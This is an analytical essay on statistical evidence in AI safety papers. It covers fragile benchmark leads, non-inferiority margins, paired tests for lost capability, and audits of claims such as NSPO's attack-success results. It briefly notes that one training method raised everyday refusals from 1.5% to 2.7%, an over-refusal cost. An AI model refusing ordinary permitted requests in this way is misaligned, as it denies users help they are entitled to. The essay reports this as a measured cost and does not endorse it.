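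Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do not report an average. In their abstract they report "improved truthfulness while largely preserving general capabilities", which separates TruthfulQA from the other four benchmarks. They are right to separate it. TruthfulQA scores rose by at least 9 points on every model, so the gain is not a fluke, and the benchmark arguably measures honesty more than ability. They are less careful in the introduction, where they call the effect on general capabilities "negligible", although one model lost 3.67 points on ARC-Challenge and another lost 3.15 on MMLU.

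### How often leads fail the checks

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, as they stood at various dates in 2025. Each leaderboard averages scores over many tests, and Oh treated each test as a separate benchmark, so the HELM project's MMLU leaderboard counts as 57 benchmarks, one per subject. On most leaderboards, Oh compared every pair of the 20 models with the best averages, or 190 pairs. The two time-series leaderboards supplied only 14 models each, or 91 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed each check on seven of the ten leaderboards.

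| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench (language) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena (yes-or-no predictions from tables) | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| Time series, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
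| Time series, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Oh reports in the abstract that "more than half" of comparisons failed. That is true across all ten leaderboards together, where 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) failed at least one check. But the rate varied a lot by field, and it was 39% and 44% on the two language-model leaderboards, which are the closest to the subject of most safety papers.

The last two rows cover the same models and data and differ only in how forecasting error is measured. Squaring gives large errors far more weight, so a single unusual dataset can decide the average. In a typical pair of models, the one with the better average squared error won on only 54% of the benchmarks, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

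A significance test would not have caught all of these fragile leads. On the squared-error leaderboard, 59 of the 91 pairs differed significantly on the Wilcoxon test and 68 failed at least one of Oh's checks, so at least 36 pairs differed significantly and still failed a check. A significant difference may even favour the model with the worse average.

Leads were most fragile among the top models. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the ten best models failed a check, compared with 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. The best models, which are the ones that state-of-the-art claims are about, tend to have similar scores (the top two were 0.07 points apart). But a small lead still passes if the model wins nearly everywhere, and a larger one can fail if it comes from two or three outliers.

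### Does it matter if a lead is fragile?

Someone who needs one model for many purposes may care only about the average. Oh accepts that the average is a reasonable way to find good models, and objects only to treating it as proof that one model is better than another. A school that chose a model to tutor chemistry by its average over the 57 MMLU subjects might get one that is weak at chemistry. Even users who want the average need the leaderboard's mix of subjects to resemble their own work. An author who means only the average can easily say so.

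Another common response is to add more benchmarks. Averages over larger samples are more stable, so this gives a more precise estimate of the average lead and the win rate, but it does not make an inconsistent model consistent. Oh argues that benchmarks often share sources and designs, so a new one may add little independent evidence. Tests on random selections of the MMLU subjects fit this argument, with 30% of pairs failing a check on 7 subjects, 41% on 27 and 39% on all 57. But correlation between benchmarks may not be the main reason the failure rate did not fall, because a model that truly wins on 55% of subjects will still win on about 55% of them when there are a thousand.

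The thresholds are a matter of judgment, as Oh admits. Lowering the required win rate from 0.6 to 0.5 cut the share of HELM MMLU pairs that failed this check from 34% to 15%. The share that failed at least one check fell only from 39% to 35%, because most of the pairs that now passed this check still failed another. Across all ten leaderboards, the share that failed at least one check stayed between 35% and 75%.

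A better defense of the thresholds is that they are very lenient. If two methods were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, each method would still have a 38% chance of winning at least six out of ten. The paired t-test, a standard test of whether an average difference is zero, multiplies the effect size by √N, where N is the number of benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, the effect size would have to reach about 0.84 to be significant at the 5% level, which is four times Oh's threshold. The three checks are so easy to pass that failing even one is a real warning and passing them all proves little.

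Oh also concedes that experienced researchers already know that rankings are noisy, and cites Demšar's paper as evidence. Oh's new contribution is to measure how often the leads are fragile. A fragile lead does not make a claim of "state of the art" false if the phrase means only "the highest average so far". For readers who understand the phrase differently, a short statement of the win rate would be enough to judge the claim.

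### When mixed results are a sign of variety

The leaderboard figures can't serve as an estimate for safety papers, because Oh compared leading models from different developers, while a safety paper usually compares several ways of treating the same base model, on fewer benchmarks. Models that share a base may give similar answers, which would shrink the differences between them but could also make those differences more consistent. The leaderboards don't show which effect is larger.

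A low win rate can mean that two methods are about equally good or that each is much better at different things, so mixed results are not always a sign of weak evidence. Oh's checks cannot distinguish these cases. Safety papers also deliberately include benchmarks that tend to trade off against each other, such as those for attack success and over-refusal. If two methods split such benchmarks evenly, the useful finding is which method wins on which benchmark, and both the average and the win rate hide this.

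Zhang and Hardt found that it is hard for a benchmark collection to have both varied tasks and a stable overall ranking. They studied 18 collections and measured how much the ranking of models differed between the tasks in each. They then made changes that should not affect which model is better, such as adding random errors to one task's answer key, and measured how far the overall ranking could move. It moved more in collections where the tasks ranked the models more differently. A collection made of one task copied many times would have a perfectly stable ranking, but it would measure only one thing.

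Ranking methods by how often they win, instead of by their average scores, solves some of these problems. It makes it harder to reach first place through a few tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that a typical model would need to train on the test data of 16 of the 57 MMLU subjects to get the best average, but on 44 or 45 to get the best mean win rate.

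But win rates have problems of their own. An example from Zhang and Hardt has three models and nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. Each model is "better on most tasks" than one rival but not the other. If the ranking counts wins over all opponents, A and B tie with ten each. If a fourth model is added that loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six, B moves ahead of A, although neither has changed. An author who reports a win rate should therefore give it separately for each important rival, as Oh's check does.

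### Luck in the top score

All of these checks treat the scores in the table as exact, but each score depends partly on which test items were chosen, and the method with the highest score tends to be one that was lucky. If six equally good methods each had an independent random error of about 2 points, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. Methods tested on the same items share some of their luck, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

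Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which they compared 173 models. They repeatedly drew a random sample of 268 tasks, ranked the models again and recorded how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on all 500 tasks. They then scaled this difference down to allow for the smaller sample. The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was probably luck. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

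On the other benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On 12 of the 14, the data were not enough to separate the top model from at least one other. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked the winners using half the items and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

Luck can inflate the top score less in a safety paper that compares six methods than on a leaderboard with 173 models. But authors often try many settings of their own method, and if they choose the best one by its score on the benchmarks they report, each setting adds another chance of a lucky high score. A larger benchmark reduces the inflation only slowly. Xu and colleagues show that, among closely matched models, it shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four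 times as many items.

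## What it takes to show that no capability was lost

Claims that a safety method preserves a model's abilities usually rest on similar scores before and after the method is applied. A finding of "no significant drop" means only that the experiment didn't detect a loss. To support the claim, the experiment has to rule out a loss above a stated size, for example by showing that any drop is smaller than 2 points.

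A model might answer 30 of 50 questions correctly before safety training and 27 afterwards, losing six correct answers and gaining three. This drop is not statistically significant, but the results are also consistent with a true loss of 15 percentage points.

### Non-inferiority testing

Medical researchers have the same problem when a new drug is cheaper than the standard one or has fewer side effects. The new drug doesn't have to work better, but it must not work much worse. Before the trial, they fix a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness and call the new drug non-inferior only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

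*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the same procedure for comparing prediction models. For a safety method, let d be the score after training minus the score before. The two hypotheses are:

- **Presumed until the data rule it out:** d ≤ −margin (the loss is unacceptable)
- **To be shown:** d > −margin (any loss is smaller than the margin)

An ordinary significance test presumes that nothing changed, so weak data favour a paper that claims no loss. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by presuming an unacceptable loss, which weak data fail to rule out because the confidence interval they produce is too wide.

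The two kinds of test can give any combination of answers. With a margin of 2 points:

| 95% interval for the change in score | Significant drop? | Loss of 2 points or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to +0.9 | No | Yes |
| −4.5 to +3.5 | No | No |
| −1.8 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −6.0 to −2.5 | Yes | No |

An author with the interval from −4.5 to +3.5 could truthfully report no significant drop, although the model may have lost 4 points. The interval from −1.8 to −0.4 shows a significant drop, but it is much better evidence that the method is acceptable.

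Some researchers test for equivalence instead, which means showing that the difference is within the margin in both directions. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). A claim that no capability was lost needs only the test that rules out a drop larger than the margin, because a gain in mathematics, for example, doesn't contradict the claim.

To support a claim that no benchmark fell by more than the margin, a method has to pass the test on every benchmark, as with "better on every benchmark". With seven independent benchmarks and 80% power on each, a method that did no harm would pass all seven tests only 21% of the time.

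### Why "zero degradation" is so rare

A finite benchmark can put a limit on a loss, but it can't show that the loss is exactly zero. Even a harmless method would normally lower some scores. Training changes some of a model's answers even if its ability stays the same, so each score is about as likely to fall as to rise. With seven benchmarks, the chance that none of them falls is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, and three or four small falls would be typical. A table with no falls suggests that the method improved the model, the researchers were lucky, or they left out some results.

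This calculation assumes that the benchmarks are independent and that no scores tie. Ties are common when very little has changed. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reran one Llama model in four ways that should have made no difference, such as on different hardware, and compared the scores with the original ones on six benchmarks. Two of the reruns scored lower on two or three benchmarks. The other two scored lower on none, but one tied on four and the other on two. Safety training usually changes far more answers than a rerun does, so ties should be less common, unless a paper rounds its scores to whole percentages.

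A changed model can get the same score as the original and still get items wrong that the original got right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected published answers from original models and from compressed versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. Each of the 1,707 comparisons covered one pair of models on one task. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers out of 198 and gained 34 others.

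### A paired test for lost ability

Developers of compressed models often claim that compression caused no loss of capability, so much of the relevant statistical work comes from that field. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. One of their examples is a version of Llama-3.1 8B that stores its working memory of the text in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The test has four steps.

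**1. Sort the items into a two-by-two table.** Both versions answer the same 25,282 items, and the researcher counts how often each was right:

| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **8-bit version right** | 9,487 | 1,042 |
| **8-bit version wrong** | 1,241 | 13,512 |

**2. Keeping only the flips**

A flip is an item that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. There are 1,241 + 1,042 = 2,283 flips, or 9.03% of the items. The other 22,999 items add nothing to the difference between the two scores.

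**3. The next step is to work out what share of the flips are losses.** Here, 1,241 of the 2,283 flips are losses, or 54.4%. The 8-bit version scores lower exactly when this share is above half.

4. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 1,241 heads in 2,283 tosses is about 0.000017, so luck is a very poor explanation.

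The test is "exact" because it uses the coin-toss probabilities themselves instead of an approximation, and "one-sided" because it looks only for losses.

The total scores were 42.43% and 41.65%, a drop of 0.79 points before rounding. Both versions answered the same questions, and most questions that were too hard for one were too hard for the other. Taking this into account gives a standard error of 0.19 points for the drop. Treating the two scores as independent samples would give about 0.44 points and make the drop look borderline. A reader can't calculate the 0.19 figure from an ordinary results table, because the total scores don't show how many questions only one version answered correctly.

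### Combining several benchmarks

The 25,282 items come from six benchmarks. The last column below divides the net loss by the variation expected from chance, using the formula (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained).

| Benchmark | Items | Lost | Gained | Change in score | Standardized drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 5,761 | 250 | 234 | −0.28 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (science) | 1,192 | 25 | 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
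| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 23 | 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 5,000 | 448 | 347 | −2.02 | 3.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12,032 | 479 | 393 | −0.71 | 2.91 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 16 | 20 | +0.53 | −0.67 |

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to turn such a table into one p-value:

- **Pooled test.** Add up all the losses and gains and treat the benchmarks as one. This gives the p-value of 0.000017 above.
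- **Largest drop.** Take the largest standardized drop, which is the one on MATH. Then simulate fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times, and count how often the largest drop is at least as big by luck. The p-value is 0.0009.
- **Fisher's method.** Calculate a p-value for each benchmark and combine them all. The result is 0.0004.

In simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a small loss spread over all the benchmarks, and the largest-drop test was best at detecting a loss on only one. Fisher's method came in between. The pooled test weights every item equally, so MMLU-Pro accounts for almost half of the result here and IFEval for about 2%.

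A pooled test can hide a loss in one ability. Another version of the same model, with 8-bit parameters, dropped only 0.11 points overall and had a pooled p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA it lost 17 correct answers and gained only 4, and the largest-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013.

Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This guarantees only that a harmless change has at most a 15% chance of being flagged, although the false alarm rate in their simulations was usually lower.

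The method raised no false alarms on the four reruns that should have made no difference, with all p-values above 0.5. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items still flipped, because computers round numbers at each step and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. On a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the pooled test detected a drop of just 0.29 points (p = 0.025).

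### Detecting a loss and ruling one out

McNemar's test can detect a loss but can't rule one out, and a low p-value doesn't show that a loss matters. The 95% interval for the 8-bit memory version's overall loss runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the loss is almost certainly real but would be acceptable under a 2-point margin. On MATH alone, the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points, so the claim of no lost capability would fail there under the same margin. An author has to say whether the margin applies to the average or to each benchmark.

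Of 309 comparisons in Singh's collection involving fairly recent compressed models, 17% had enough evidence to show equivalence within 2 points, and 6% had a statistically significant difference. For the other 78%, neither test gave an answer. An author could have written "no significant difference" about 94% of the comparisons, but fewer than a fifth of those had evidence of equivalence.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged. None of them stated a margin in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". Singh could assess 11 of the claims numerically and, using an estimate of how many answers had flipped, found that ten had enough items to test for equivalence within a 2-point margin. Most of the authors could probably have run a proper equivalence test on their existing data.

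### The dispute over flips

Researchers disagree about whether flips are themselves a sign of damage. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models usually scored within 2 points of the originals, but up to 13.6% of their answers flipped. They recommended reporting the flip rate, or a measure of how far the models' output probabilities differ, alongside accuracy.

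They also explained why losses and gains often balance. When a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, its chosen option tends to score well above the next best. Wrong answers are more often near ties, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. In one 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. The model had started with more correct answers than wrong ones, but enough of the wrong answers became correct to offset the losses.

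Kübler and colleagues object that the 2-point limit for a "negligible" difference was arbitrary, and that many smaller losses are statistically significant. They also point out that flips occur even when the model has not changed. One compressed version in their study flipped 8.71% of items without losing accuracy (1,095 losses and 1,106 gains), while the version with 8-bit memory flipped 9.03% and got worse. A rule that flagged models with more than 5% flips would flag both versions.

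The two groups are partly answering different questions. Dutta and colleagues want a compressed model to behave like the original, so every changed answer counts against it. Kübler and colleagues want to know whether it has become less accurate. For a safety method, accuracy is the better test of a preservation claim, because the method is supposed to change how the model behaves. But Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers in open-ended conversations, judging by GPT-4's ratings and their own reading. The argument about flips does not address that finding, because a model's writing may get worse while its multiple-choice scores stay the same.

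### How many items it takes

Flips also determine how precise a comparison can be. If the two models are about equally accurate, then:

standard error of the difference = √(flip rate / number of items)

With a flip rate of 10%, this is 2.2 points on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and 1.0 point on a benchmark of 1,000 items. To find how many items a test needs, Singh uses the formula

items needed = flip rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) / margin)²

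with the margin written as a fraction, so 2 points is 0.02. The number 1.645 limits the chance of passing a method whose true loss equals the margin to 5%, and 0.842 gives 80% power if the true loss is zero. The results, rounded, are:

| Flip rate | To rule out a 1-point loss | 2-point loss | 3-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 340 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,550 | 690 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 1,400 |

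Halving the margin takes four times as many items. At a 10% flip rate, GPQA-Diamond has only enough items for a margin of about 5.6 points. These figures are minimums because they assume a true loss of exactly zero, which few methods have. If a method's true loss is half a point, ruling out a 1-point loss at a 10% flip rate takes about 25,000 items instead of 6,200.

Singh presents the formula as one for two-sided equivalence, but it fits the one-sided test better. With the number of items it gives, each of the two one-sided tests has 80% power, but both succeed only about 60% of the time. Showing two-sided equivalence with 80% power takes nearly 40% more items.

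The flip rate is hard to guess in advance. In Singh's collection, the typical rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, although GPQA is the harder test. A 2-point margin therefore requires about 2,160 items on MMLU and 750 on GPQA. These rates come from compressed models. Safety training may well cause more flips, especially if it changes all of a model's parameters, so authors would have to measure the rate for their own method.

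These calculations also leave out the variation between training runs, which matters for any claim about a *method*. Suppose a method has no true effect, but its results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who trained the model once would have only a 64% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss, even on a benchmark with unlimited items.

One of Singh's experiments suggests how much a small random choice can affect scores. Two common compression methods use a sample of text to adjust the compressed model, and Singh repeated both with five different samples. In five of eight comparisons, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher. On MMLU, the variation between samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of test items. The experiment involved no retraining, so it doesn't measure how much training runs vary, but it shows that an interval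 based only on test items can be much too narrow.

### Three recent claims

The wordings below come from papers published in 2026. None of them states a margin.

**"Minimal safety tax."** The researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* added about 1% of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the text from which a model learns. They describe the cost as "minimal" and put it at no more than 4 points on average over seven ability benchmarks. These are the results for the unmodified model and for the three variants, which received the documents at different stages, in percent:

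| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49 |
| Documents throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 45 |
| Later stage of training only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47 |
| Very end of training only | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47 |

The figure of 4 points comes from subtracting rounded averages. Averaging the seven scores in the table gives 49.3 and 44.7, a loss of about 4.6 points. Losses on some benchmarks were much larger. The variant with documents throughout lost 11 points on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 11 on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Since guessing scores 50% on PIQA, the model went from 16 points above guessing to 5. The paper describes MMLU as largely consistent, but two variants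 lost 6 points on it.

The researchers are open about most of this. They print the full table, mention the "notable variance across benchmarks" and call the losses "far from catastrophic", which is fair. They also explain that they lacked the resources to repeat the training and measure how much the scores vary by chance. Part of the loss may therefore come from random variation between training runs, but an 11-point drop on a benchmark with well over a thousand questions is too large to be explained by which questions were in the test. "An average loss of 2 to 5 points, with larger losses on some benchmarks" would have been more accurate than "minimal".

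**"No evidence of capability degradation."** Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as honesty and caution. They compared the result with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training:

| Benchmark | Change | 95% interval |
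|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The wording is accurate, and on science and software engineering the evidence supports a stronger claim, because the intervals show that the model improved. On instruction following, the interval includes a loss of 3 points. A 90% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, would have its lower end at about −2.7 and would just rule that loss out. Whether the researchers can rule out a 3-point loss therefore depends on which interval they use, which is a good reason to choose both the interval and the margin in advance.

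In one caption, the researchers make the slightly stronger claim that the training "does not degrade" the tested abilities, but the instruction-following result is too imprecise to show this. They also report that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, a small loss of usefulness that none of the four ability benchmarks measures.

**"Modest drops."** *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate module to steer a model's answers away from harm, without changing the model itself. The main results include only one measure of ability, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. An appendix adds two ability benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its score fell from 55% to 53% on 1,000 MMLU questions and from 64% to 61% on 500 GSM8K mathematics problems.

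Chen and colleagues do not report how many answers flipped between correct and incorrect. At a flip rate of 10%, the 95% intervals for the change in score would run from about −4.0 to 0.0 points on MMLU and from −5.8 to −0.2 on GSM8K, so the data would not rule out a loss of 3 points on either benchmark. Pooling the two gives a net loss of about 35 correct answers out of 1,500. This loss is probably real, because the one-sided p-value would be about 0.002 at a flip rate of 10% and still only about 0.02 at 20%.

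Chen and colleagues reasonably call losses of this size "modest" and give the numbers alongside. But they also write that alignment "need not come at the cost of expressiveness or utility", and their own benchmark results are evidence against that.

### Who should set the margin

Choosing a margin means judging how much ability is worth giving up for safety, which can't be settled by statistics. A 3-point loss in mathematics may not matter in a customer service chatbot but could matter a great deal in a tutoring program. *Beyond Point Estimates* recommends basing the margin on knowledge of the field. Authors have an interest in a wide margin, so the simplest protection is to make them commit to one before they see the results.

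*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set out to show that eight models performed about equally well. It fixed a margin of 5 points in advance and also reported the results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers with a stricter or looser standard can look up the result they need.

Margins chosen after the results deserve less trust. In *PRISM* (2026), a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the researchers labelled the analysis exploratory and noted that nobody had established that a 7-point difference is negligible in practice. In Singh's audit, one claim had too few items under the planned 2-point margin. Singh then reinterpreted the plan, using the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, and the number of claims with too few items rose to five. Singh later withdrew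 this reading as a mistake, because a measured result is not a standard that anyone had set, and the number went back to one.

Researchers who have no margin can still report the largest loss that fits their data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from proof of equivalence. A bound of 6 points, for example, is useful, but it doesn't mean that a loss of 5 points would be acceptable. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes only that the training it studied preserved what the model could do "within the resolution of this evaluation", which was about 2 to 3 points.

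There are two more reasons to keep margins narrow. First, gains and losses should be held to the same standard, as with "matches or beats". If a 1-point lead counts as a win, a 3-point loss can't be negligible. Second, small losses add up. A developer may apply several safety methods in turn, and five methods that each lower a score by just under 2 points could together lower it by almost 10. To prevent this, the developer has to compare the final model with the original, not only with the version from the previous step.

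In a non-inferiority drug trial, the margin is the largest shortfall that still counts as non-inferior. It has to be smaller than the standard drug's known advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a drug that did nothing could pass. For a language model, the equivalent limit might be the gap in ability between the model and the next smaller one in its family. If safety training reduces ability as much as switching to the smaller model would, few users would call the loss negligible.

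## Checking an abstract against its tables

A reviewer can check most claims of superiority or preservation in about half an hour, with only the paper and a calculator:

1. Write the claim out in full: on which benchmarks, for which models, and compared with which rivals or with the base model.
2. Mark every cell. For a superiority claim, note whether the method beats, ties with or loses to the best rival. For a preservation claim, note whether the score rose or fell from the base model's.
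3. Multiply each gap by the size of the benchmark, to see how many test items it amounts to.
4. Compare the gaps with the reported variation between runs, after checking that this variation is plausible.
5. Look for small losses that mostly point the same way.
6. Compare the wording of the same finding in the abstract, the introduction and the results section.

The third step takes the longest because many papers put their benchmark sizes in an appendix or leave them out. Most benchmarks have a standard size that is easy to look up.

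### NSPO's safety claim

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (ICLR 2026) presents NSPO, one of PolicyAlign's rivals, and its abstract contains both kinds of claim. In NSPO, a model answers requests, a safety classifier scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A mathematical constraint on the training is supposed to protect the model's other abilities.

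Niu, Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that their method, NSPO, "outperforms existing methods by a large margin" on safety "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks", including mathematics, code and following instructions. They tested two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on seven safety benchmarks against eight other methods, so the safety claim covers 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 comparisons. The ability claim covers seven general-task benchmarks and two models, or 14 comparisons with the base model.

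The next table marks the safety cells. It shows attack success rates in percent (lower is better), with the best rival named in brackets.

| Benchmark (prompts) | NSPO, Llama | Best rival, Llama | Result | NSPO, Qwen | Best rival, Qwen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 0.06 | 0.06 (DPO-S) | Tie | 0.29 | 0.00 (W-DOOR) | Loss |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (not stated) | 2.23 | 1.86 (BFPO) | Loss | 0.52 | 1.35 (BFPO) | Win |
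| HarmBench (400) | 0.18 | 2.81 (W-DOOR) | Win | 0.50 | 0.51 (W-DOOR) | Win |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 1.33 | 2.33 (PeCAN) | Win | 0.67 | 1.33 (BFPO) | Win |
| SORRY-Bench (440) | 16.81 | 12.79 (PeCAN) | Loss | 19.54 | 15.00 (W-DOOR) | Loss |
| HarmfulQA (1,960) | 0.12 | 0.34 (BFPO) | Win | 0.11 | 0.31 (W-DOOR) | Win |
| ALERT (about 2,500) | 1.00 | 1.86 (W-DOOR) | Win | 0.81 | 3.40 (W-DOOR) | Win |

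Against the best rival in each of the 14 cells, NSPO wins nine, ties one and loses four, so it is not "better on every benchmark". That comparison is harsh, because the best rival changes from cell to cell. Against any single rival, NSPO wins at least 12 cells, and it wins 106 of the 112 comparisons overall. It also has the lowest average on both models, with 3.1% against 4.3% for the best rival on Llama and 3.2% against 3.8% on Qwen. "Safer than each rival on most benchmarks" would be accurate, and "state of the art" is accurate if it means the best average.

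Some of the wins are very small. On JailbreakBench, the Llama model trained with NSPO gave 4 harmful answers in 300 (three runs of 100 prompts), while the one trained with PeCAN gave 7 and the untrained model gave 6. On Qwen, NSPO gave 2 and PeCAN gave 4. The Qwen win on HarmBench is 0.01 points, which is less than the 0.08 points that a single answer adds in three runs of 400 prompts. The wins on ALERT are larger, at about 20 prompts on Llama and 65 on Qwen. The losses on SORRY-Bench are also larger, at about 18 and 20 prompts out of 440.

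For step 4, a simple rule is to call a gap clear if it is more than twice the combined spread, which is

√(spread of NSPO² + spread of the rival²)

By this rule, five of NSPO's wins and two of its losses are clear, and the other seven cells are too close to count as either. One of the clear losses, on AdvBench, is a difference of only one or two prompts. The phrase "by a large margin" is accurate for HarmBench on Llama and ALERT on both models, but not for the safety results as a whole.

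### Checking the spreads

According to their captions, the main tables give the standard deviation over three independent runs. Counting benchmark items can test this too. On SORRY-Bench, one prompt is worth 0.23 points, so if three runs differ at all, their standard deviation is at least 0.1. But Niu and colleagues report 0.01 for NSPO on Qwen. On AdvBench, the reported 0.29% can't be the average of three full runs, since four harmful answers in 1,560 make 0.26% and five make 0.32%. Two runs, one with one harmful answer and the other with two, would give the reported average and its standard deviation of 0.10.

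The spreads on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, have a different explanation. For all ten rows of Qwen results, the reported figure equals

√(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

to two decimal places. This is the uncertainty from the choice of questions in a single run. The evaluation software that the researchers used for GSM8K prints this number next to each score, so they may simply have copied it into the wrong kind of column. As a result, the table doesn't show how much GSM8K scores vary between runs.

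These look like slips in reporting, and they don't consistently favour NSPO. But they make it worth looking for a second measurement of the same thing. The appendix has several, because Niu and colleagues retrained the Qwen model many times while varying one setting at a time. Three of those versions appear to match the main settings or come very close:

| Benchmark | Main result | Version with 1,024 samples | Version with cutoff 0.0005 | Version with 40% of the data |
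|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | 19.54 ± 0.01 | 23.86 | 22.95 | 21.82 |
| SuperGPQA (higher is better) | 27.68 ± 0.02 | 28.81 | 29.09 | 28.98 |
| OlympiadBench (higher is better) | 39.00 ± 0.02 | 38.50 | 39.10 | 37.60 |

The same method, with nearly the same settings, gives scores that differ by 1 to 4 points, roughly a hundred times the reported spreads. Fraser and colleagues found similar differences when they changed only the seed. The discrepancy also makes NSPO's losses on SORRY-Bench look somewhat worse and its SuperGPQA score on Qwen look somewhat better. Even the untrained Qwen model's ALERT score differs, at 8.62% in the main table and 3.52% in the appendix, so the two evaluations can't have been identical.

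### NSPO's ability claim

The scores before and after NSPO training were:

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Change | Qwen before | Qwen after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | −0.15 | 71.71 | 71.74 | +0.03 |
| SuperGPQA | 23.18 | 22.47 | −0.71 | 27.72 | 27.68 | −0.04 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.23 | −2.92 | 94.35 | 94.33 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | +0.98 | 81.65 | 81.96 | +0.31 |
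| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | −0.45 | 74.80 | 75.05 | +0.25 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.70 | 5.00 | −0.70 | 37.80 | 39.00 | +1.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.43 | +0.06 | 24.07 | 24.05 | −0.02 |

On Qwen, the scores rise or barely change, so the claim holds up well. On Llama, five of the seven fall. That pattern alone is weak evidence of damage, since a harmless method would lower at least five of seven independent scores 23% of the time. Most of the falls are also small. The drop on MMLU is about 20 questions out of 14,000. The drop on OlympiadBench is about 60 problems if the researchers used the whole collection of 8,476, or about 5 if they used one of the much smaller subsets common in such papers.

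On AlpacaEval, a judge compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of Alpaca-7B, an early and fairly weak chatbot. The Llama model lost about 31 of these comparisons before training and 54 or 55 afterwards. That is an increase of about 75%, though it looks minor when the score is near 100%.

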